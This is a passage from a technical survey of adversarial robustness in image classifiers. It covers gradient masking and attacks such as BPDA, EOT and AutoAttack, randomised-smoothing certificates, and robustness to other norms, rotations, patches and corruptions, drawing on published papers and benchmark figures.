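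A defence shatters the gradient if it contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32, so that 106 becomes 96. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which feeds the rounded image through the network as usual but computes the gradient as though rounding had left the image unchanged. If the gradient for this pixel is positive, the attacker keeps raising the value until it reaches 114, the most that a budget of 8 allows. The network then receives 128 instead of 96, so rounding has turned a change of 8 into a change of 32.

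Other defences make the gradient random by altering the image or the network differently each time the network runs. A gradient computed from one random draw may be useless for the next. Attackers can get around this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). One of the nine defences switched off neurons at random, and its developers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

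Another defence resized and padded each ImageNet image at random. Its developers had called an attack on the full range of random choices "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left the network with 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues ran the full attack with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

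Gradients can also vanish or explode. Some defences repeatedly adjust the image before classifying it, which makes the computation equivalent to a very deep network. The derivatives of its layers multiply together, and the product can shrink towards zero or become extremely large. The attacker can bypass this adjustment by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged. BPDA also works against such defences, and lowered the accuracy of PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one, from a claimed 46% on CIFAR-10 to 9%.

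Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the seven defences that masked gradients. The seventh was Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image a generative model can produce. Their attack on it succeeded for 45% of images.

### Signs that a gradient is masked

Developers can check for masking without knowing its cause. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should not occur if the gradients are useful:

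- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Such an attacker can replace the picture entirely, so the attack should always succeed.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack has missed.
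- A much larger budget does not make the attack much more successful.

The developers of thermometer encoding had published such a result without recognising it. Their defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. They intended this to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 80% under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

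Adversarial training shows none of this. In Mądry and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10, longer attacks did more damage than shorter ones, and white-box attacks did more than black-box ones. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence with iterative methods, running between 100 and 10,000 steps as needed. They measured 47% accuracy, so they could not refute the original claim of 45.8%. The only other defence they could not break was a variant of adversarial training that claimed much less robustness. Its accuracy was about 15% at a perturbation budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for Mądry and colleagues' method.

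### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after its developers have finalised it. Almost no developers tested their defences this way in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. To check whether these tests had made published results reliable, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences recently published at leading conferences. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, and most of the defended networks ended up no more robust than undefended ones. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

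One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss is nearly flat for a short distance and then jumps. The gradient reflects only the flat stretch. When combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255.

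Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradients at 20,000 random points around the current image at each step, which gave them the overall slope of the loss. After 100 steps, accuracy had fallen to 0.16%, so the defence had destroyed almost all the benefit of adversarial training. As in catastrophic overfitting, a network gains little from training against an inner attack that finds only harmless perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

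Other defences try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. One adds random noise to the image and rejects it if the network's scores change too much. Its developers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The detector exploits the way standard attacks work. PGD makes the network abnormally confident, while attacks that minimise the perturbation stop so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the label.

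Tramèr and colleagues avoided both by altering the target image until the network gave it the same scores as an ordinary image of another class. The network then responded to the altered image much as it would to an ordinary one, and the detector caught only 17% of attacks. A version that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none.

These attacks used existing techniques, and the original tests had failed mainly because the developers had applied those techniques badly. Some had maximised a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even finding its maximum could have missed an adversarial example. Others had relied on transfer attacks to check for gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they rarely disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

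A classifier built from generative models showed another of the signs above. When its developers attacked it on MNIST with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image the same grey, its accuracy did not fall to zero.

### AutoAttack

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, and the developer of a defence has little incentive to do it well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

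Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD uses the same step size throughout, and a poor choice can leave it moving around a maximum of the loss without reaching it. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget so that it can explore the whole allowed region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving.

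The usual loss function can fail too. Let $z_i$ be the network's score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the corresponding probability. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

If the network is almost certain of the correct label $y$, the probability of every other class is close to zero, and so is the gradient. A developer can cause this by accident. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 0, and the first class is correct. The other two have a combined probability of 0.12. Multiplying all the scores by 100 never changes the predicted label, but it reduces this probability to about $10^{-87}$. A computer using standard 32-bit numbers stores this as zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD cannot use it to find an attack.

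Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with this fault. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better. They proposed a loss that such scaling cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is positive only when another class scores higher than the correct one. It is −0.4 both for scores of 5, 3 and 0 (−2/5) and for scores of 500, 300 and 0 (−200/500).

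| Part of AutoAttack | How it searches | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps of adjustable size | Robustness that depends on a badly chosen step size |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | Gradients that vanish because the network is overconfident |
| FAB | Uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label, for nine wrong classes | Adversarial examples that attacks on the loss miss |
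| Square Attack | Changes random squares of the image, with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients | Gradient masking |

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. It measured lower accuracy than published in all but two cases, and for 13 networks the gap exceeded ten percentage points. They called adversarial training one of the few approaches that nobody had defeated. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe AutoAttack as the default benchmark.

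Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's claim for AutoAttack, which they present as a minimum test that every new defence should pass. A fixed test can use far less computation than an adaptive attack. The attack on k-winners-take-all computed two million gradients for each image, whereas the two Auto-PGD components of AutoAttack together take 1,000 steps. A low score under AutoAttack is therefore enough to refute a claim of robustness, but an unusual defence that scores well still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

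The extra attacks lower the accuracy of adversarially trained networks only slightly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with a loss from Carlini and Wagner is usually only about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. This supports Mądry and colleagues' conjecture for networks trained with their method, but k-winners-take-all shows that the conjecture is false for defences in general.

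### A recent case: classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a label for each image and learns only from correct guesses, whereas in ordinary training the correct label determines the update for every image. Half of the guesses are uniformly random, and the rest are drawn from the network's own probabilities. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD from 5.0% to 55.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 88.5%.

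The attack had an L2 budget of 7.0, about four times the L2 norm of the largest perturbation that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. This is enough to change every pixel value by 32/255. A network that keeps more than half its accuracy against such large changes should raise suspicion, and the paper's other results show two of the signs of gradient masking.

Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinarily trained network left the new network with 8.3% accuracy, compared with 48.8% for examples built on the new network itself. When Zou and colleagues raised the attack budget from 0.5 to 3.5, the accuracy of the ordinary network fell from 53.9% to 14.3%, but that of the network trained by reinforcement learning fell only from 71.2% to 65.5%.

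The advantage almost disappeared under AutoAttack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the new network with 16.7% accuracy and the ordinary one with 15.4%. Square Attack left them with 12.0% and 11.6%, respectively.

The drop from 55.8% to 16.7% probably reflects a change of norm as well as a better attack. Zou and colleagues give the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 without stating the norm. But the ordinary network was more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, which should not happen if the budgets were the same. The AutoAttack scores are much closer to those for plain PGD under the L∞ norm at 8/255, which were 13.4% for the ordinary network and 15.8% for the new one. So at the standard L∞ budget, reinforcement learning adds almost no robustness even against plain PGD.

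To find out why L2 PGD had failed, Zou and colleagues compared the gradients at consecutive steps of the attack. For the ordinary network, the cosine of the angle between them was about 0.8, so the steps mostly pointed the same way. For the new network it was about −0.2, so the steps partly cancelled out. Zou and colleagues also attribute the failure to the new network's smaller gradients. This explains the attack's slow progress through the input space less convincingly, because their PGD takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is. Repeated reversals can mean that the steps are too long, a problem Auto-PGD was built to correct.

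Zou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them, so they recommend combining it with adversarial training. The combination reached 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. Both figures are low because they come from a small network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of only 3/255. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.5% under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark.

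The combined network still shows a sign of masking. Under the L2 attack, its accuracy was 46.9% on adversarial examples built using the network itself but 22.6% on examples transferred from the network with adversarial training alone. Zou and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for their method, and they acknowledge that one might reveal further weaknesses.

### The record on CIFAR-10

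Since 2020, the public leaderboard RobustBench has ranked networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and Peng and colleagues raised this to 71.07% by modifying the network's architecture. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024.

| Year | Network | Attack | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
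| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues' defence, re-tested by Athalye and colleagues | PGD, 100 steps or more | 47% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | AutoAttack | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | AutoAttack | 73.71% |

The two early figures come from weaker attacks than AutoAttack, so the real improvement is probably slightly larger than the table suggests. All the later networks use adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues used the TRADES loss with a ten-step inner attack, much as a developer might have done in 2019. The main change was scale. Their best network trained on 500 million samples, counting repeats. About one in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image, and the rest came from a pool of 300 million synthetic images made by generative models. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The researchers chose the network and dataset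 sizes using scaling laws, formulas fitted to many smaller training runs. The best network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, and an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can still fool it on about one in five of the images it would otherwise label correctly.

### Certified robustness

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given budget changes the label the network gives a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have such a proof. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues used exact checks to produce certificates for small networks on MNIST, but exact checking is too slow for large networks.

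Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard analysis in 2019. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and outputs the label that the network gives most often. Suppose that the network gives this label to a noisy copy with probability at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

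$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the outcome of the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof uses the fact that a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one. It makes no assumption about how the attacker searches, so gradient masking cannot inflate the result.

The guaranteed L2 radius is often small. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, it is 0.58. The corners of the L∞ box of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image are at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the image, so this certificate covers an L∞ budget of only about 2.7/255.

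Covering the whole box with the same noise would require the network to give a different label to at most about two noisy copies in a trillion. The developer has to estimate $p$ by sampling and cannot confirm a rate that low. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the developer could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. More noise would increase the radius but make the images harder to classify.

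Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 against large perturbations. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) similarly describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, and says the radii certified by randomised smoothing are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see. Smoothing also requires much more computation for each prediction, because the network has to classify many noisy copies of each image.

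## Attacks that differ from those used in training

Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss over one set of perturbations, usually an L∞ box of fixed size. Attackers are not limited to this set, so researchers have also tested adversarially trained networks against larger perturbations, perturbations measured in other norms, rotations, stickers and simulated weather. Some protection usually carries over, but often very little.

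### A larger budget

If no perturbation of up to 8/255 changes a network's label for an image, an attack with a smaller budget cannot change it either, because the larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allows. An attack with a larger budget may still succeed. In the linear example above, classifier B gave an image a margin of 0.6, which was enough to survive an attack at 8/255. An attack at 16/255 subtracts 0.63 from that margin, which makes it negative and flips the label.

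Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik measured this effect in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), using a network that tells the faces of ten celebrities apart. They trained the network at an L∞ budget of 4, on a scale from 0 to 255, and then continued training at 8, 16 and 32 in turn. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at various attack budgets.

| Last training budget | Clean accuracy | Attack at 2 | Attack at 4 | Attack at 8 | Attack at 16 |
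|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 44.0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 94.7% | 85.7% | 46.6% | 5.1% |
| 8 | 96.2% | 93.2% | 88.9% | 69.4% | 9.6% |
| 16 | 90.6% | 88.1% | 83.8% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| 32 | 80.9% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 63.8% | 43.6% |

The network trained with a budget of 4 kept about half of its accuracy against attacks with a budget of 8, and almost none against attacks with a budget of 16. Training with a larger budget helps against larger attacks but lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The network trained with a budget of 32 did worse than the one trained with 16 against every attack except the largest.

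Weak attacks are especially misleading outside the budget used in training. At a budget of 8, the network trained at 8 was 75.5% accurate under seven steps of PGD and 69.4% accurate under twenty. At a budget of 16, its accuracy fell from 31.5% under seven steps to 9.6% under twenty.

### Another norm

The L1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes it makes to the values in an image, so an attacker with an L1 budget can change a few values a lot. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses an L1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, for CIFAR-10. This is enough to change seven values from 0 to 1, whereas under an L∞ budget of 4/255 no value can change by more than 4/255. But the L∞ budget allows all 3,072 values to change by 4/255, which gives an L1 norm of about 48, six times the L1 budget. Neither set of allowed perturbations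 contains the other, so resistance to one does not guarantee resistance to the other.

There is also reason to expect them to conflict. Tramèr and Boneh analysed an artificial task in which every input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature $x_0$, and $d$ weak features. The strong feature equals $y$ with some fixed probability and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

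Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$. Any one of them is nearly useless, but their sum has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of only 100, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. Two attacks have very different effects on this task:

- With an L∞ budget of 0.06, the attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The sum now indicates the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94.
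- With an L1 budget of 2, the attacker can move the strong feature from 1 to −1. Spending the same budget on the weak features would change their sum by at most 2, which is negligible next to 300.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack but fails under the L1 attack, and the reverse is true of a classifier that uses only the weak features.

No combination of features avoids the problem. An input whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be a +1 input after the L∞ attack or a −1 input after the L1 attack. The two cases have the same distribution, so any label the classifier gives is right in one case and wrong in the other. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the accuracies of any classifier under these two attacks add up to 100%, so a classifier that always answers +1 does equally well on average.

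They caution that this task is much simpler than real data and does not show that adversarial examples are inevitable. Their theorem predicts a trade-off, which they then looked for in real images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255 had 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks but only 16.4% under L1 attacks. Protection transferred much better in the other direction, as a network trained on L1 attacks had 66.2% accuracy under L1 attacks and 53.4% under L∞ attacks. The theorem treats the two norms alike, so it does not explain this asymmetry.

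The results on MNIST were more misleading. A network trained at an L∞ budget of 0.3 also seemed to resist L2 perturbations of length 2, with 78.1% accuracy under PGD. But its accuracy was 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, not gradients. The network withstood every L2 attack tested on 11.3% of images, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network.

The cause is the thresholding that Mądry and colleagues had found in such a network. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot push a black pixel past the threshold of about 0.3, but an L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise 25 black pixels to 0.4. Below the threshold, the filters' gradient is zero, so PGD cannot use it to find which pixels to raise. Adversarial training had made the network robust to L∞ attacks, the kind used in training, but against L2 attacks it had only masked the gradient.

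### Rotations and shifts

Tilting a photograph slightly can change almost every pixel value by more than any usual budget allows, without changing what the photograph shows. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width in each direction, or three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because this attack has only three parameters, an angle and two distances, they could try every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. They counted an image as robust only if the network labelled all 775 versions correctly.

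| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | One random transformation | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |

L∞ training gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts of the image on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it made the network more vulnerable, mostly to shifts. When the attacker could only shift the digits, accuracy was 34.1% for the L∞-trained network and 89.8% for the ordinary one. With rotations alone, both networks had an accuracy of about 71–72%.

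Tramèr and Boneh extended their artificial task to this case by arranging the features on a grid. A shift can move the strong feature to a position where it is hidden among weak ones. A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring every position the strong feature could occupy and relying on the remaining weak features, but it then fails under the L∞ attack. They prove that the average error rate under the two attacks approaches at least one half as the number of possible positions grows. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction allows 49 positions.

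Gradient attacks also work poorly for rotations and shifts. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps on the angle and the two shift parameters reduced accuracy to 62.7%, whereas choosing the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 20.1%. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift, they found many low local maxima where a gradient method gets stuck. Mądry and colleagues had found maxima of nearly equal height for L∞ perturbations, so their conjecture about first-order attacks does not automatically extend to rotations.

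Adversarial training works against rotations and shifts if the developer trains on them. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the full search rose from 2.8% to 69.2%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. Training on a single random transformation gave 58.9% under the same search. On ImageNet, a single random transformation raised accuracy under the search from 31.4% to just 32.9%, but training on the worst of ten raised it to 52.8% with no loss of clean accuracy.

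### Visible patches

An attacker who can put a sticker on an object does not need to hide it, so the sticker's pixels can be any colour, though there are few of them. In the linear example with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, an L∞ attack at 8/255 moved the score by 0.96. A patch of 7×7 pixels covers under 5% of a CIFAR-10-sized image and contains 147 values. If each value could change by 1, the full range, in the harmful direction, the patch would shift the score by 1.47.

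Wu and colleagues adversarially trained networks at several L∞ budgets and tested them against simulated versions of two known attacks. One attack fills the frame of a pair of glasses, 6.5% of the picture, with an adversarial pattern to fool face recognition. The other adds stickers to a stop sign. In the best results they reported, accuracy against strong attacks was below 40% for the faces and below 50% for the stop signs. The most robust face network was also less than 70% accurate on clean images.

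L∞ training might have failed because L∞ attacks are either too hard to learn to resist or too unlike stickers. The results at different L∞ budgets favour the second explanation, since training made the face networks much more robust to L∞ attacks. Randomised smoothing did not solve the problem either, with accuracy below 20% against the glasses, though slightly above 60% against the stickers.

The alternative was to train on something closer to a sticker. Wu and colleagues generated each training example in two stages:

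1. They slid a plain grey rectangle over the image and kept the position with the highest loss. A faster version checked only positions where the input gradient was large.
2. They fixed the rectangle there and ran PGD on the pixels inside it, with a budget of half the full brightness range.

After this training, the traffic-sign network had over 90% accuracy under the sticker attack and still labelled every unaltered stop sign correctly. The test set contained only 40 stop signs, so each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The face network also became much more resistant to the glasses and remained robust to square patches covering up to 20% of the picture.

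None of the training rectangles had the shape of glasses, so adversarial training can protect against an attack that was not used in training. The important similarity was that both attacks make large changes in a small region. Results from other fields also suggest that the similarity between the training attack and the later attack matters more than the norm. Wu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Liang Tong and colleagues in which training on norm-bounded changes did protect malware detectors against realistic evasion.

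Patches remain effective against common image classifiers. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), ready-made patches lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 76.1% to 29.8% and that of VGG-16 from 78.3% to 46.5%. Adding random noise to the patched images lowered accuracy further.

### Image corruptions

Noise, blur, fog and heavy compression degrade images without an attacker choosing the worst case. RobustBench also ranks networks by their accuracy on a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Adversarial training improves this accuracy, although its purpose is to defend against attacks.

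| Training | Network | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | No | 94.8% | 73.5% |
| L∞ at 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | No | 85.3% | 76.4% |
| L2 at 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | No | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| L∞ at 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 92.2% | 82.8% |
| L2 at 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes | 95.7% | 88.2% |
| AugMix | WideResNet-40-2 | No | 95.1% | 88.8% |

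The ordinary network in this table is smaller than the adversarially trained ones, so part of their advantage may come from size. The L2 and L∞ networks are easier to compare because they have the same design. Without extra data, L2 training gives 8.5 percentage points higher accuracy than L∞ training on corrupted images. Its accuracy on clean images is also 5.6 points higher, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

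AugMix, which trains on mixtures of several randomly altered versions of each image, uses no attacks and takes less computation. It slightly outperforms even the L2 network with extra data. Combining the two approaches can help further. A small ResNet-18 trained with AugMix and a form of adversarial training reached 89.6%, compared with 84.1% for that adversarial training alone. The two best networks on the leaderboard reach 92.8%, and neither relies on adversarial training. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2022.

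### Training on several attacks at once

If protection is specific to the attack used in training, the obvious remedy is to train on more attacks. Tramèr and Boneh generated one adversarial example of each type for every training image, then trained either on all of them, which lowers the average loss, or only on the one with the highest loss. The last column below gives accuracy under both attacks, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under each one.

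| CIFAR-10 training | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack | L1 attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, highest loss | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Training on the more damaging of the two attacks gave the best combined accuracy. Accuracy was about five percentage points lower under L∞ attacks and four points lower under L1 attacks than for networks trained on one type alone. Clean accuracy barely changed. These drops are far smaller than in the artificial task, where robustness to one attack cancelled out robustness to the other.

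The network withstood the L1 attack on 62.5% of images and both attacks on 61.1%, so the L∞ attack also failed on almost every image where the L1 attack failed. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the attack. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, and the researchers suspect that the networks partly memorised those images because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

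On MNIST, the loss of accuracy was much larger. Networks trained on a single type of attack and tested against that same type had 91.1% accuracy for L∞, 78.5% for L1 and 71.8% for L2. A network trained on the strongest of the three attacks for each image had only 52.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of them. Gradient masking was partly responsible. The network had again learned to threshold its input, so the gradient-based L1 and L2 examples used in training were weaker than they seemed.

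An attacker can also combine perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that use a fraction of the size limit for one type and the remaining fraction of the limit for the other. Against a linear classifier, such a mixture is no stronger than the better of the two attacks alone. If an L∞ attack can shift the score by 0.9 and an L1 attack by 0.7, half of each shifts it by 0.8. The result was similar for CIFAR-10 networks, where mixing L∞ and L1 perturbations lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

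Rotations do not simply add a number to each pixel, so this argument does not apply to them. A network trained on both L∞ perturbations and rotations with shifts had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to pick one, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine reduced amounts of each. On MNIST, allowing combinations lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Training on a list of attacks therefore does not cover their combinations.

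The computation needed to generate the examples grows in proportion to the number of attack types, and the developer has to know the types in advance. A 2025 paper by Sihui Dai and colleagues, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, instead fine-tunes a network whenever a new attack appears. Naive fine-tuning makes the network less robust to the earlier attacks. Dai and colleagues prove that the gap between a network's robustness to two attacks is bounded by how far each attack moves its class scores. Penalising that movement during training reduced the loss of robustness in their experiments on small image datasets.

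### Benchmarks of unforeseen attacks

A developer who tests only on known attacks can't tell how a network will handle new ones. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping a set of attacks for testing only. The six attacks are an L1 attack, smooth warping of the image, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, and artificial fog, snow and striped texture. The attacker uses gradients to choose each attack's settings, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. The optimised snow was lighter than random snowfall but fooled networks more often.

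Raw accuracies under such different attacks are hard to compare, because a weak fog attack would make every network look robust. Kang and colleagues therefore divided a network's accuracy by the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieved:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

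Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy of the tested network under attack $A$ at budget $\varepsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the accuracy of the best network trained against $A$. If the networks trained against $A$ average 60% over the six budgets and the tested network averages 30%, the tested network scores 50. Using six budgets matters because a network can seem to resist a new attack at small budgets and then fail at larger ones. The final score averages the results for the six attacks.

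The table shows scores for networks trained on 100 classes of ImageNet. The training budgets are on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | Unforeseen-attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞ at 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞ at 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞ at 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞ at 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2 at 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
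| L2 at 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |
| L∞ at 16 and L2 at 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training helps against attacks not used in training, and L2 training more than tripled the ordinary network's score. The exception was fog, against which L2 training did not help substantially. By comparison, networks trained on the same attack used to test them scored above 80, and often above 90.

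Raising the L∞ training budget above 8 made networks more robust to L∞ attacks, at least up to 16, but less robust to the unforeseen ones. Kang and colleagues interpret this as overspecialisation. The loss of clean accuracy could also lower the score, but it does not fully explain the drop, because the network trained with an L2 budget of 4,800 had even lower clean accuracy and still scored 50.5. Someone who tested only L∞ robustness would have chosen the network trained at 16 over the one trained at 4, and would have had worse protection against the unforeseen attacks.

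Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the best score by only 0.2. Methods that didn't use adversarial examples scored lower. In a separate comparison of networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, AugMix raised the score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. These tests used targeted attacks, which must make the network choose a particular wrong class, here picked at random. Untargeted attacks are easier because any error counts as success, so accuracy against them would be lower.

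Later benchmarks tested a wider range of attacks. A 2023 revision of the same project, led by Max Kaufmann, added 18 new attacks outside the usual norms. *MultiRobustBench*, published by Dai and colleagues the same year, tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every network did worse than random guessing against the attack that was most effective on it.

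### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Many such models use CLIP, a network from OpenAI that turns an image into a list of numbers, and pass its output to a language model. An attacker who alters the image can therefore influence the text. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Christian Schlarmann and colleagues applied adversarial training to the image encoder alone:

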